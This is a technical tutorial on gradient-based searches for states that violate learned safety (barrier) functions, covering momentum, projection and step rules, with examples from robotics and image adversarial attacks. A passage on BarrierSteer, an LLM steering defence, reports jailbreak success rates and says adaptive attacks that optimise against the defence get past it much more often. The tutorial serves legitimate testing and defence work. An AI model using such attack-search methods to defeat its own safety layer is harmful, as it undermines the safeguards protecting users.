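# Gradient-based search for worst-case inputs of a learned safety function: momentum, projection and random restarts

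## Learned barrier functions and what a worst-case search looks for

A barrier function h assigns a number to every state of a system, zero or more if the state counts as safe and negative if it does not. A state is the list of quantities that describes the system at one moment, such as a drone's position, tilt and speeds. Control engineers use barrier functions to keep robots and vehicles out of dangerous states, and in recent years they have begun to train neural networks to serve as h instead of writing a formula by hand. A trained function can be wrong at states nobody has checked. One common way to look for such states is a worst-case search, which starts at some state, computes which way the function slopes, and moves downhill to try to reach a state where a safety requirement fails.

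The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set, and the zero level, where h(x) = 0, is its boundary. (Part of the literature uses the opposite sign and puts the safe states at or below zero.)

### The condition that keeps a system inside

Separating permitted states from forbidden ones is not enough to keep a system safe. A car travelling at speed towards a wall one metre away is still in a permitted state, but it cannot brake in time. A barrier function must therefore also satisfy a condition on how the system moves.

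Write the system as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, f describes the system's own drift, and g describes the effect of the input u, which a controller chooses from the set U of inputs that the motors can deliver. By the chain rule, h changes at the rate ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), where the gradient ∇h(x) lists the slopes of h along each coordinate. For systems without inputs, Nagumo worked out in the 1940s when trajectories that start in a set stay in it: exactly when h is not decreasing anywhere on the boundary, provided that the gradient does not vanish there. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the modern condition back to that theorem. It applies inside the set as well as on the edge, and requires at every state x that

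max over u in U of ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside, where h is large, the right-hand side is well below zero and h may fall quickly. Near the boundary the allowance shrinks, and on the boundary h may not fall at all. With the simple choice α(h) = γh, for a constant γ > 0, a controller that respects the inequality guarantees h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0))e^(−γt), so a value that starts positive can decay towards zero but never cross it. The general theorem in Ames and colleagues needs the condition to hold throughout the domain and the gradient of h to be non-zero on the boundary. Any Lipschitz continuous controller (roughly, one whose output has no jumps or infinitely steep changes) that always picks an input satisfying the inequality then keeps the system in the safe set.

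A one-dimensional example shows how a plausible barrier can fail. Let x be the lean of an unstable load that drifts outwards at a speed equal to x, and let u be the speed added by a motor, so ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1. Take h(x) = 1.2 − x as the proposed barrier. The input that most increases h is u = −1, which gives ḣ = 1 − x. With α(h) = h, the barrier condition becomes (1 − x) + (1.2 − x) ≥ 0, which fails for every x above 1.1. The states between 1.1 and 1.2 still count as safe under h, but at x = 1.2 the load moves outwards at a speed of 0.2 even when the motor pushes inwards at its limit.

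The state x = 1.05 passes the test, even though the drift there is already stronger than the motor and the load can no longer be saved. The condition is local, so meeting it at one state guarantees safety only if it also holds at the states the system may reach next. A single violation in the safe set can therefore invalidate the guarantee for states some distance away.

### Why engineers now train barriers

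Engineers long had no general, scalable method for finding a good h. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, survey the older options. Design by hand takes intuition and luck. Sum-of-squares optimisation handles only polynomial dynamics, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomials. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability solves a differential equation, usually on a grid over the state space, and Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022), in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, say it is usually limited to six or seven state variables. A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, and its input layer grows only in proportion to the number of state variables. Liu and colleagues trained one for a quadcopter balancing a pendulum, a system with ten state variables.

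Learned barrier functions have more recently been applied to language models. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a hidden state, a long vector of internal activations. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, which treats this vector as the state of a system that changes over time. The method uses five-layer networks trained on responses labelled safe or unsafe, with every hidden state given the label of its whole response. The networks are trained to output at least zero on safe states and at most −ε on unsafe ones, for a small ε > 0. As the model generates text, a closed-form rule checks the barrier condition at each token and, where it fails, shifts the hidden state just far enough to satisfy it.

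The learned barrier cut the average share of attacks that drew harmful output, across nine known methods, from 51.19% to 0.83% on Ministral-8B and from 19.50% to zero on Gemma-2-9B. Its training data came from the same nine methods, applied to other harmful requests. Tran and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which optimises against the defended model and which they had kept out of training. The barrier reduced that attack's success rate from 74% to 19.6% on Ministral-8B and from 70% to 53% on Gemma-2-9B, where results with the barrier varied widely between runs. It therefore helps much less against an attacker who searches for its weak points. Tran and colleagues note that their guarantees hold only if the learned barrier captures the intended property. *Winning a Won Game* (2026), on safety filters for systems with unknown equations, gives a similar warning about learned functions.

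### Errors between the samples

The barrier conditions apply to every state, but a training program can evaluate them at only finitely many points. It samples those points at random, adds a penalty wherever a condition fails, and adjusts the network to reduce the penalties. Dawson and colleagues stress that a total penalty of zero is only statistical evidence that the barrier is valid.

The error in a learned barrier is sometimes tiny. In one test in *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026), the trained barrier's zero level was at an angle of 0.7824 radians and the target's was at 0.7854, a difference of about a sixth of a degree. Other errors are serious despite their small extent. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) points out that the regions where a condition fails can be so thin that they fill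 a negligible fraction of the domain, so uniform sampling may miss them.

Samples do suffice under stronger assumptions, and *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020) derives a set of them. The core argument is that if every state lies within a distance ε of some sample, h is at least δ at every sample, and h changes by at most L per unit of distance, then h ≥ δ − Lε everywhere. This is enough if Lε ≤ δ. However, the number of samples can become very large, since halving ε in ten dimensions takes about 2^10 = 1,024 times as many. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) instead computes the loss over whole sets of states, so a loss of zero proves the barrier valid.

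Learned barrier functions fail often enough in tests to matter. Even with a worst-case search during training, Liu and colleagues found that 99.00% of the boundary states they tested met the condition, compared with 78.68% for a hand-designed barrier. At the worst state they report, the learned h was still falling at a rate of 15.19 under the best available input. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues examined 24 networks on systems with two to six state variables and showed that seven were not valid barriers.

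### Three margins

A learned barrier function can violate any of three requirements. Each requirement has a margin that is negative where the requirement fails. A worst-case search minimises one of these margins over the states where its requirement applies.

| Margin | Formula | Where it applies | What a negative value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-set margin | h(x) | States that must count as safe, such as all starting states | A state that should be permitted lies outside the safe set |
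| Unsafe-set margin | −h(x) | States known to be unsafe | A dangerous state counts as safe |
| Rate margin | max over u in U of ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), plus α(h(x)) | States with h(x) ≥ 0 | Every available input lets h fall too fast |

An unsafe state with h exactly zero also violates the barrier conditions, even though its margin is zero rather than negative. The small ε in BarrierSteer's training loss guards against this case.

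Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, give the same requirements for systems that move in discrete steps. The rate condition then simplifies to requiring that the next state after any state with h ≥ 0 also has h ≥ 0. They also show that a designer can meet the requirements on starting and unsafe states by construction, using a barrier of the form h(x) = 1 − softplus(N(x) − N(x₀)) − B(x). Here N is the network, x₀ is the starting state, softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) is always positive, and B is a fixed function that exceeds 1 on every unsafe state and stays near zero on typical safe ones. Whatever the weights of N, h is negative on the unsafe states and about 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.31 at x₀, so only the motion requirement needs a search.

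BarrierSteer, by contrast, models the hidden state as ẋ = u with no limit on u. Where the gradient of h is non-zero, some correction raises h arbitrarily fast. Where the gradient is zero, h has zero rate of change, and α(h) is non-negative in the safe set. The rate margin therefore cannot be negative there. Within this model, any violation must come from an error in the learned boundary, such as a hidden state that leads to harmful text but still has h ≥ 0.

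A negative rate margin on the boundary is a failure under any α, because α(0) = 0. Deeper inside the set, it may mean only that the chosen α is too strict. In the leaning load example, the rate margin at x = 1.15 is −0.1 with α(h) = h and zero with α(h) = 3h, while at x = 1.2, on the boundary, it is −0.2 for every α.

A low value of h is a violation only where h is required to be high. On unsafe states, h should be low. Between the states known to be safe and those known to be unsafe, there is often a band where h is unconstrained, and a negative value there restricts the system's movement without making it less safe. A program that minimises h over the entire state space may therefore return mostly dangerous states with correct scores. Interpreting a search result requires knowing the domain of the search.

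### Finding a violation and proving there is none

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses "falsification" to mean the search for a single violation, or counterexample. Verification is the proof that a system meets its requirements, which for a barrier means that no violation exists anywhere in the domain. One state with a negative margin is enough to show that the barrier condition fails, and anyone can confirm it by evaluating the margin there, regardless of how the state was found. A search that finds no violation doesn't rule one out at the states it didn't visit, so verification requires other methods.

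The survey deals mainly with black boxes, systems whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about. For example, a tester can feed a disturbance into a traffic simulator and observe whether a collision follows, but gets no slope showing how to make the disturbance worse. Corso and colleagues mention gradient-based optimisation as an option only if one relaxes the black-box assumption. That assumption does not apply to a learned barrier, because its owner has the weights. Backpropagation, the routine that computes derivatives with respect to the weights during training, can also compute them with respect to the state, and one backward pass yields all n slopes. This holds even for networks too large for formal proof, which Corso and colleagues would test as black boxes.

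For the safe-set and unsafe-set margins, the gradient is ∇h or −∇h. The rate margin contains ∇h, so its gradient involves second derivatives of h, along with derivatives of f and g. If the dynamics exist only inside a simulator that gives no derivatives, the gradient of h is still readily available, but the gradient of the rate margin is not. The rate margin also includes a maximum over inputs. Liu and colleagues compute it using the standard observation that some corner of U is always a best input, because the rate is linear in u apart from a constant and U is a polytope (a region with flat sides). The program evaluates the corners and keeps the best, which takes sixteen evaluations for a box of four inputs.

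Networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z), are piecewise linear, so ∇h jumps from one piece to the next and the second derivatives within a piece are zero. Dawson and colleagues recommend smooth units such as tanh for continuous-time systems. However, tanh flattens out for large inputs, where the gradient can nearly vanish. For this reason, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), which trains the closely related Lyapunov functions used to prove stability, supplements its gradient search with a particle swarm, a search method that needs no derivatives.

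### A plateau with one well

Flat regions also arise from the way people label data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that act on camera images. A person can easily label an image as safe or failed but can hardly say how close it is to failure. A classifier trained on such labels tends to give nearly constant scores on each side of the boundary between safe and failed images, with a near-jump at the boundary, and the barrier function computed from it is also flat on each side.

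A simple function captures the difficulty. On the box [−1, 1]^n, let

h(x) = 0.5 − max(0, 1 − |x − b|/r), with r = 0.1,

where |x − b| is the straight-line distance from x to a fixed point b that lies at least 0.1 from every face of the box. Suppose that every state in the box must count as safe, so that the safe-set margin is h itself. At a distance of 0.1 or more from b the function is a plateau at 0.5. Closer in, it drops along a cone-shaped well of depth 1, passes zero at a distance of 0.05 and reaches h(b) = −0.5. The failure region, the connected set of violations, is the ball of radius 0.05 around b. A training set with no point in that ball produces a loss of exactly zero.

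Inside the well, the gradient has length 1/r = 10 and points directly away from b, so a step against it heads straight for the worst point. The descent can fail only if the step size is badly chosen. On the plateau, the gradient is zero. A state at a distance of 0.11 from b has the same value and gradient as one at the far end of the box, so a search starting on the plateau has no information about whether a well exists or where it is. Whether a plain gradient run succeeds depends on its starting point, and the chance that a random start lands in the well depends on the dimension n.

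Real networks are rarely this flat, and a slight tilt in the plateau may lead a search towards the well or away from it. The example is also simpler than most real networks, with a single smooth-sided well and no shallow dips where a run could stop before it reaches a violation.

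## One search run: gradient steps and projection

A single run starts at one state and follows the slope of the margin m(x) downhill, where m(x) can be any of the three margins. The search domain D is the set of states where the requirement applies. The run has two settings, the step size η and the maximum number of steps T.

1. Draw a starting point x at random from D.
2. Evaluate m(x). If it is the lowest value so far, store x as the best point.
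3. If m(x) < 0, stop and return x as a violation.
4. If the run has already taken T steps, stop and return the best point, marked as no violation.
5. Compute the gradient ∇m(x) and step against it, to y = x − η∇m(x).
6. Replace y with the nearest point of D (the projection of y), call that point x, and go back to line 2.

The leaning load again serves as the example, with α(h) = h and the safe half of the line, from 0 to 1.2, as the domain. The rate margin is m(x) = 2.2 − 2x, which has a constant slope of −2. From x = 0.6 with η = 0.1, each step moves x outwards by 0.2, and the margin goes from 1.0 to 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. The run stops after three steps at x = 1.2. Without line 3 or projection, it would continue to 1.4 and 1.6, where the margin is lower still, but h already scores those states as unsafe and the rate condition does not apply there.

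Line 2 stores the best point because a step of fixed size can increase the objective, so the last point may be worse than an earlier one. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* also tests the points along the run as possible counterexamples. Its program continues after the first counterexample because it collects violations as training data.

The limit T is hard to choose well. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, studied searches for small image changes that make a classifier fail, and recorded the step at which each search reached its best value. That step varied greatly between images, and the default limit in AutoAttack, a widely used testing package, mostly ended the search too early. Even their own limits of 500 and 1,000 steps were sometimes too short. The testing tool in *CGDTest* (Nagisetty, Graves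 and colleagues, 2023) returns "incomplete" when time runs out, which is a fair label for line 4.

An alternative is to stop when no small permitted move would lower the margin further. Liang and colleagues use a solver with such a test, so a user can see whether a run met this condition or ran out of steps. The test is unreliable where the margin is flat, because the gradient there is zero. A run that starts on the plateau of the one-well example passes immediately, without having searched.

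The choice of function to descend also matters. Training losses penalise only broken conditions, with terms such as max(0, −m), and *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* runs its gradient search by climbing the training loss. Wherever the conditions hold with the required slack, that loss and its gradient are zero. Taken literally, the update therefore never moves a starting point in such a region, and only makes existing violations worse. The paper gives these penalty terms as a further reason for using a particle swarm. Descending the margin m avoids this problem without extra computation, because the margin can still have a nonzero gradient where it is positive.

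### Raw, normalised and sign steps

Line 5 uses the raw gradient, so each step has length η|∇m|. Near the bottom of a smooth dip, the gradient shrinks and the steps get shorter, so the run can settle. Where the margin slopes gently, the steps are also short and the run hardly moves. The right η also depends on the units of h, because multiplying h by ten makes every step on the safe-set margin ten times as long, even though the zero level of h stays the same. Raw steps suit a smooth margin whose typical slope the tester has measured.

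A normalised step, y = x − η∇m/|∇m|, always covers the distance η, so it is a sensible rule when slopes differ by orders of magnitude from place to place. Because η is a length in state space, an engineer can choose it by looking at the domain. However, the run keeps jumping around a minimum unless η shrinks over time. The program also has to handle a gradient of zero, where the formula divides by zero.

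A sign step, y = x − η sign(∇m), uses only the sign of each slope and moves every coordinate up or down by η. It lowers the linear approximation of the margin more than any other step that changes no coordinate by more than η, so it is a natural choice for a box. In n dimensions its length is η√n if no slope is exactly zero. The angle between a sign step and a gradient step can be large, and it approaches 72 degrees if one slope in ten is much larger than the rest.

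Sign steps make sense only if a change of η means roughly the same thing in every coordinate. A drone's tilt in radians and its speed in metres per second have no common scale. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* divides each coordinate by its largest permitted value, so the domain becomes the box [−1, 1]^n and a sign step covers the same fraction of every range.

The best direct comparison of sign steps and raw steps comes from image classifiers. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) searched for changes to images that would make a classifier fail, changing each pixel value by at most a small ε. They measured the share of images that the classifier still got right, so a lower figure means a stronger search. On one network, raw steps were ahead after one step, at 58.74% against 65.51%, but the sign runs began at random points and the raw runs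 at the original image. After seven steps, sign steps were ahead, at 43.19% against 44.54%. Sign steps also did better in 15 of 19 other combinations of network and ε.

Yang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to clipping. After seven sign steps, 86.9% of the pixel values had reached the edge of their range, compared with 59.1% after raw steps. Clipping also discards the size of the raw gradient. A coordinate that overshoots the edge slightly and one that overshoots it by far more both end up on the edge, and the next small reversal moves both off it. They instead keep an unclipped copy of the point, add each raw gradient to the copy, and clip only when evaluating the network. This gave 42.88% in the same test, and it matched or beat sign steps in all 19 combinations.

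It is uncertain how far this carries over to barriers. The image search covers a tiny box around one picture, where strong changes evidently tend to lie at the edges. A barrier search covers a whole range of operating states, and violations may lie anywhere inside it. The raw rule also needed far larger step sizes, chosen from a list that ran from 1 to beyond 30,000, because the slopes at the input were small. Reusing one rule's η for another will therefore mostly test the wrong step size.

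### Returning to the domain

For a box, projection means clipping. Each coordinate above its upper limit or below its lower limit is set to the limit it crossed, and the others stay as they are. This gives the nearest point of the box, because the squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate and clipping minimises each term separately. After the search reaches a face of the box, later steps can still move along that face.

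A ball with centre c and radius R is as easy. If y lies outside, the program shortens the line from c to y until it has length R:

y → c + R(y − c)/|y − c|.

For domains that combine a box and a ball, Liang and colleagues describe the usual sequence for ordinary straight-line distance, which is to clip the point to the box and then rescale it to the ball. If the ball's center c is in the box, the rescaled point lies between c and a point of the box, so it is in both sets. However, it may not be the nearest such point to the starting point. Take a unit ball around the origin and a box that limits the first coordinate to ±0.2 and the second to ±2. From (2, 2), clipping gives (0.2, 2) and rescaling gives about (0.10, 0.99), while the nearest permitted point is about (0.20, 0.98). The difference hardly matters for finding violations, because any permitted point with a negative margin counts as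 one.

The boundary h(x) = 0 is a more interesting domain, since a negative rate margin there is a failure under every choice of α. It is also a curved surface with no ready formula for the nearest point. A run can stay close to it in two moves. First it removes from the gradient the part that points off the surface, and steps along what is left:

y = x − η[∇m − (∇m·∇h)∇h/|∇h|²].

This step follows the flat tangent plane, so on a curved surface it ends slightly off. The second move corrects that. To first order, moving from y by s∇h changes h by s|∇h|², so h returns to zero if s = −h/|∇h|². The correction is therefore

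y → y − h∇h/|∇h|²,

with h and ∇h taken at y.

On the unit circle, with h(x) = 1 − |x|², a step of 0.1 along the tangent at (1, 0) leads to (1, 0.1), where h = −0.01. One correction reduces the error to about 0.000025, and a second reduces it to less than a billionth. Liu and colleagues return to the boundary by plain descent on |h| at a fixed rate of 0.01. Their method needs no division, but on this circle each step would change h by about 0.04, so the point would bounce back and forth across the boundary.

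The division also causes trouble where ∇h is close to zero, because the correction becomes very large. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) uses nearly the same formula to push a robot's planned movements back to a required barrier value. It adds a small constant to |∇h|² and caps the multiplier of the gradient at 1. A boundary search can use both changes, but it must then check that |h| is small before counting a point as on the boundary.

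If the domain is the whole safe set, the program needs this correction only after a step that makes h negative. If the states must also stay in a box, it can alternate between clipping them to the box and applying the correction a few times. Neither procedure is guaranteed to find the nearest point in the domain, and if a run fails to return to the domain, it should discard the step.

### A margin with its own optimisation inside

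The program has to compute the rate margin's maximum over controls at every step of the search. For a box of controls, it can do so without trying the corners one by one. Suppose that each control u_j may vary by r_j on either side of a midpoint c_j. Let a_j = ∇h·g_j be the effect of control j on h, where g_j is the j-th column of g. The rate of change of h contains each control only through the term a_j u_j, so the best choice is the upper limit where a_j is positive and the lower limit where it is negative. The margin then has the closed form

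m(x) = ∇h·(f + gc) + r₁|a₁| + … + r_k|a_k| + α(h)

for k controls. This takes k absolute values, while listing the corners takes 2^k evaluations. With four controls the saving is trivial, but a box of twenty controls has 1,048,576 corners.

Liu and colleagues' drone fits this form after a change of variables. Its permitted thrusts and torques do not form a box, but they depend linearly on four rotor commands, each between 0 and 1, so the maximum over commands again has one simple term per rotor.

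To get the gradient of m, the program can hold the best control fixed and differentiate everything else, because a small move of x does not change which corner is best, except where some a_j is zero. At those states control j has no effect on h, and |a_j| has a crease, like the bottom of a V. A search for low margins tends to move towards these creases, since control j cannot raise the margin there. The slope of |a_j| changes sign at the crease, so steps of fixed size zigzag across it.

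If the control enters the dynamics non-linearly, the best control may lie in the interior of the box, and finding it can require a second search within the first. If this inner search stops before reaching the maximum, it underestimates the maximum and therefore the margin, which can produce false violations. The tester then has to recheck each violation with a more thorough search over controls, whereas one evaluation is enough with the closed form.

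Several barriers at once bring in another inner optimisation. If a state counts as safe only when h₁ to h_K are all non-negative, the safe-set margin is the smallest of them, and its gradient jumps whenever a different barrier becomes the smallest. Tran and colleagues merge their barriers into one smooth function,

B = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁) + … + e^(−κh_K)),

where a larger κ follows the minimum more closely. B never exceeds the smallest barrier and falls short of it by at most ln(K)/κ, which is 0.16 for five barriers and κ = 10. A search that descends B has a smoother slope to follow, but it can return a point where B is negative and every barrier is still positive. Evaluating the smallest barrier at that point exposes the false alarm.

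### Domains without a usable projection

Boxes and balls cover only a few kinds of domain. Liang and colleagues note that for most other distance measures, including those that approximate human perception, nobody can derive a formula for the projection. One alternative is to replace the constraint with a penalty and use gradient descent to reduce the penalty and the margin together.

Nagisetty and colleagues built their tool on this idea. It translates a logical condition on the input into a penalty function that is zero when the condition holds. It adds the penalties of two conditions joined by "and" and multiplies those joined by "or". Each run then steps against the sum of the gradients of the penalty and the network's output. On ordinary image tests, where projection works, the tool's combined score for speed and success was about 6% worse than AutoAttack's, but it could also handle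 geometric distortions of images, which AutoAttack could not express. However, a run may settle on a compromise between reducing the penalty and reducing the output. A point with a negative margin and a penalty above zero lies outside the domain and is not a valid counterexample, so the tool stops only when the penalty is exactly zero.

A penalty still requires someone to write the constraint down, and nobody can do that for the hidden states of a language model. Each possible text produces one point in a high-dimensional space. These points are scattered, and finding the nearest one to a given vector would mean searching through texts. A gradient step on the hidden state will almost certainly leave this set of points, so the search may end at a vector that no prompt produces. Tran and colleagues trained their barrier on hidden states from real queries and responses, so its value at such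 a vector may be an extrapolation.

Such a vector is hard to judge against the unsafe-set margin, because someone has to know that the state is unsafe and there is no text to label. Some of these vectors may still be relevant, since BarrierSteer overwrites hidden states during generation, and the shifted vectors need not correspond to any text either. The right domain for the search is the set of states that the model reaches with steering switched on. An attack that optimises the prompt stays within this set by construction, but it must search over discrete words, so the steps and projections above do not apply directly.

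A milder case comes from robotics, where a decoder can turn a latent vector (a learned, compressed description of the state) back into something testable. Ravula and Ramesh compress the seven joint angles of a robot arm and the three coordinates of its gripper into seven latent numbers, and plan movements by gradient steps on those numbers. One term of their objective, proportional to |z|² for a latent vector z, pulls the plan back towards the region that the training data occupied. Outside that region, the decoder can return joint angles and a gripper position that do not belong together. A tester could calculate the gripper position from the decoded angles and discard any violation where it disagrees with the decoded position.

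The |z|² term makes impossible states less likely, but it does not ensure that the barrier's output matches what the arm does. Ravula and Ramesh therefore tested every plan in a separate geometric simulator. At their best setting for a fixed obstacle, 18% of the plans still hit something, even though the planner applied the barrier's correction whenever a step violated the condition. They warn that a step that is safe in latent space can decode into an unsafe motion. The reverse presumably happens too, so a latent violation needs the same simulator test before it counts as a failure of the real system.

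Binary labels produce plateaus and near-jumps here too. Ravula and Ramesh replaced a collision classifier that had both with a barrier whose output is unbounded. They trained the barrier to reach at least 1 on safe states and at most −1 on unsafe ones, and the share of successful plans rose from 63.6% to 75.6%. This is only indirect evidence of better slopes, because the new planner also handled obstacles in a separate correction step. The two loss terms that enforce these thresholds become zero once the barrier passes them, so they don't prevent a plateau beyond 1 or −1.

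Nakamura and colleagues mix the latent vectors of safe and failed images in random proportions and penalise the network if its slope at the mixed vector differs from a chosen value. In a simulated driving task, this cut the largest change between consecutive time steps from 1.2 to 0.17, and the network separated safe from failed images about as well as before. The researchers also prove that the steepest slope of the resulting barrier grows at most in proportion to that of the function it comes from, if the system's dynamics do not amplify differences too strongly.

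For a worst-case search, the penalty is more useful than the theorem. The theorem only limits how steep the barrier can be, and a perfectly flat function satisfies any such limit. The penalty discourages flat regions as well as steep drops, which gives a run a slope to follow between the safe and the failed states. But a mixture of two latent vectors need not correspond to any image, so the slope improves partly at states that the robot never meets. A run can pass through these states on its way down, as long as the tester checks that its endpoint is a real state.

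### Overshooting a narrow well

A badly chosen step size η can ruin the search even when the box is simple and the gradient is exact. In the one-well example, the margin falls with slope 10 from the rim of the well, 0.1 from b, and becomes negative 0.05 from b. With raw steps and η = 0.005, each step inside the well moves 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 straight toward b. A start between 0.05 and 0.1 from b therefore lands less than 0.05 away and reaches a violation in one step.

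With η = 0.02, the step covers 0.2. A run that starts 0.08 from b overshoots it and lands 0.12 away on the other side, on the plateau, where the gradient is zero and the run stays put. The same happens from any start between 0.05 and 0.1 from b. Clipping can't help, because every face of the box is at least 0.1 from b and so lies on the plateau or the rim. A run now finds a violation only if it starts at one, so the useful starting region shrinks from a ball of radius 0.1 to one of radius 0.05, which in ten dimensions has 1/1,024 of the volume.

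When η is between 0.01 and 0.015, the run can also get caught in a loop. With η = 0.012 each step covers 0.12, so a run that starts 0.06 from b jumps to the point 0.06 away on the opposite side, then back again, for all T steps. The margin is 0.1 at both points, so the run never finds a violation. For this well, every start inside the rim succeeds if η is at most 0.01 and the run has enough steps. Above 0.015, a run succeeds only if its starting point is already a violation.

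Inside the well, normalised steps of length 0.05 behave exactly like the raw steps with η = 0.005, but sign steps do not. In ten dimensions, a sign step of total length 0.05 changes each coordinate by about 0.016. If the start is 0.09 from b, almost entirely along one axis, the step moves that coordinate closer to its target but moves the other nine away from theirs, so the distance falls only to about 0.088.

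A tester cannot choose η to match the slope of a well they have not found. The standard protection is a line search, which checks the margin after each step and, if it has not fallen, goes back and tries a step half as long. From a start 0.08 from b with η = 0.02, the first step lands on the plateau, where the margin is 0.5. That is higher than the starting margin of 0.3, so the program rejects the step. The half step covers 0.1 and lands 0.02 from b, where the margin is −0.3. One extra evaluation of the margin rescues the run from any start inside the well. A line search does not help a run that starts on the plateau, because the gradient there is zero and there is no step to shorten.

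## Momentum and added noise

A plain gradient step depends only on the slope at the current point. Where the margin falls gently the run creeps, and in a shallow dip it stops. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running sum of past ones. The run stores a second vector v, the velocity, which starts at zero, and lines 5 and 6 of the search become

v ← βv + g,

x ← Π(x − ηv),

where g is the gradient ∇m(x), η is the step size and Π is the projection onto the domain. The discount β lies between 0 and 1, and β = 0 gives back plain descent. At the common choice β = 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago still counts with a weight of about 0.35.

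If the gradient stays constant, v after k steps is g(1 + β + … + β^(k−1)) = g(1 − β^k)/(1 − β). As k grows, the step approaches

ηg/(1 − β),

which at β = 0.9 is ten times the plain step. The velocity passes half of that limit at the seventh step and 90% of it at the 22nd. Over its first ten steps, such a run covers as much ground as 41 plain steps.

Some programs use v ← βv + (1 − β)g instead. With a constant β this only rescales v, so the limiting step is ηg, which at β = 0.9 is a tenth of the limiting step in the other form. A tester who copies a published η therefore has to know which form it was chosen for.

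Momentum also carries a run across dips. Suppose the margin falls steadily, rises again at the same steepness for a short stretch, and then falls further. A plain run steps back and forth at the bottom of the dip. A run that arrives at full speed has a velocity of 10 in units of the gradient, and after k steps uphill its velocity is 20 × 0.9^k − 10. The velocity stays positive for six steps, during which the run climbs a distance of about 24 plain steps, so it gets over any rise shorter than that.

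The same speed can carry a run over a violation. If the plateau of the one-well example tilts very slightly, so that the gradient there points straight at the well, a plain run with normalised gradients and η = 0.02 crosses the well in steps of 0.02 and cannot miss a failure region 0.1 wide. With β = 0.9, a run at full speed takes steps of 0.2, the width of the whole well. It lands in the well about once, with an even chance of hitting the failing half, and then leaves on the other side. In at least one published experiment, momentum did worse than plain descent. One precaution is to evaluate the margin at a few points along each long step, which needs no extra gradients.

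On a perfectly flat plateau momentum changes nothing, because a sum of zero gradients is zero.

### Velocity at the edge of the domain

Projection corrects x but does not change v. Suppose one coordinate has reached the upper face of a box at full speed, and the slope then reverses because the other coordinates have moved, so the gradient now favours going back inside. The arithmetic is the same as in the dip. If the new gradient is as large as the old one, the velocity points outwards for six more steps, clipping cancels each of them, and the coordinate leaves the face on the seventh. If the new gradient is a tenth as large, the coordinate leaves on the 23rd step.

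The simplest remedy is to set v to zero in every coordinate that has just been clipped. The coordinate can then leave the face as soon as its gradient changes sign, and the search keeps its velocity along the face. For a ball, or for a search on the surface h = 0, the program subtracts the part of v perpendicular to the surface. On the surface h = 0 it must do this at every step, because the direction of ∇h changes as the search moves.

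Resetting all of v at each clip is cruder. When a run slides along a face with its gradient still pointing outwards, every step is clipped, so the resets would turn momentum off completely.

An older form of momentum avoids most of the problem by itself. The heavy-ball method, which Polyak introduced in 1964, has no separate velocity and adds β times the last displacement:

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t − ηg_t + β(x_t − x_(t−1))).

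This is the same algorithm as the velocity form when η and β are constant and there is no projection. *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks* (Long, Tao and colleagues) uses the version with projection. Both points in the difference have already been projected, so a coordinate that has stayed on a face for one step has zero displacement and no momentum pushing it outwards.

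Another approach is to change variables so that every intermediate point stays inside the box. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Carlini–Wagner attack does this. For the box [−1, 1]^n, one can write each coordinate as x = tanh(w) and search over w without limits. The gradient in w then contains the factor 1 − x², which is about 0.02 at x = 0.99, so a coordinate close to a face moves away from it slowly.

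Velocity that keeps pointing outward does no harm if the violations lie on the faces of the search region, where the strongest image changes tend to be. A barrier can fail anywhere in its domain, so zeroing the blocked velocity components is the safer default when searching for barrier violations.

### Sign steps, step halving and rescaling

Most published experience with momentum in worst-case search comes from image classifiers. In 2018 Dong and colleagues combined it with sign steps in a method called MI-FGSM (momentum iterative fast gradient sign method). Written for minimisation, it is

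v ← βv + g/‖g‖₁,

x ← Π(x − η sign(v)),

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Dividing by it gives every past gradient the same total size, so one very steep point cannot dominate the sum. The sign then discards the length of v. Each coordinate moves by η however long the run has gone in one direction, and momentum affects only the choice of direction.

Dong and colleagues wanted attacks that transfer, meaning that an image computed on one network also fools another whose weights the attacker cannot see. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) measured transfer on 1,000 images with ten steps per run. On the network used to compute the changes, sign steps succeeded on 99.6% of images without momentum and on 100% with it. On a different network, DenseNet-121, momentum raised the success rate from 24.9% to 47.2%.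 This larger gain does not apply to a barrier search, because the tester has the weights of the function under test.

Tao and colleagues also ran a harder, more relevant test, searching for image changes that would fool three networks at once. The search had full access to the networks and a budget of only ten steps. Plain sign steps succeeded on 91.9%, 84.4% and 80.1% of images for the three networks, and adding momentum raised these rates to 97.5%, 95.7% and 93.1%. Nesterov's variant, which computes the gradient at the point the velocity is about to reach, did no better, at 97.3%, 95.4% and 91.8%.

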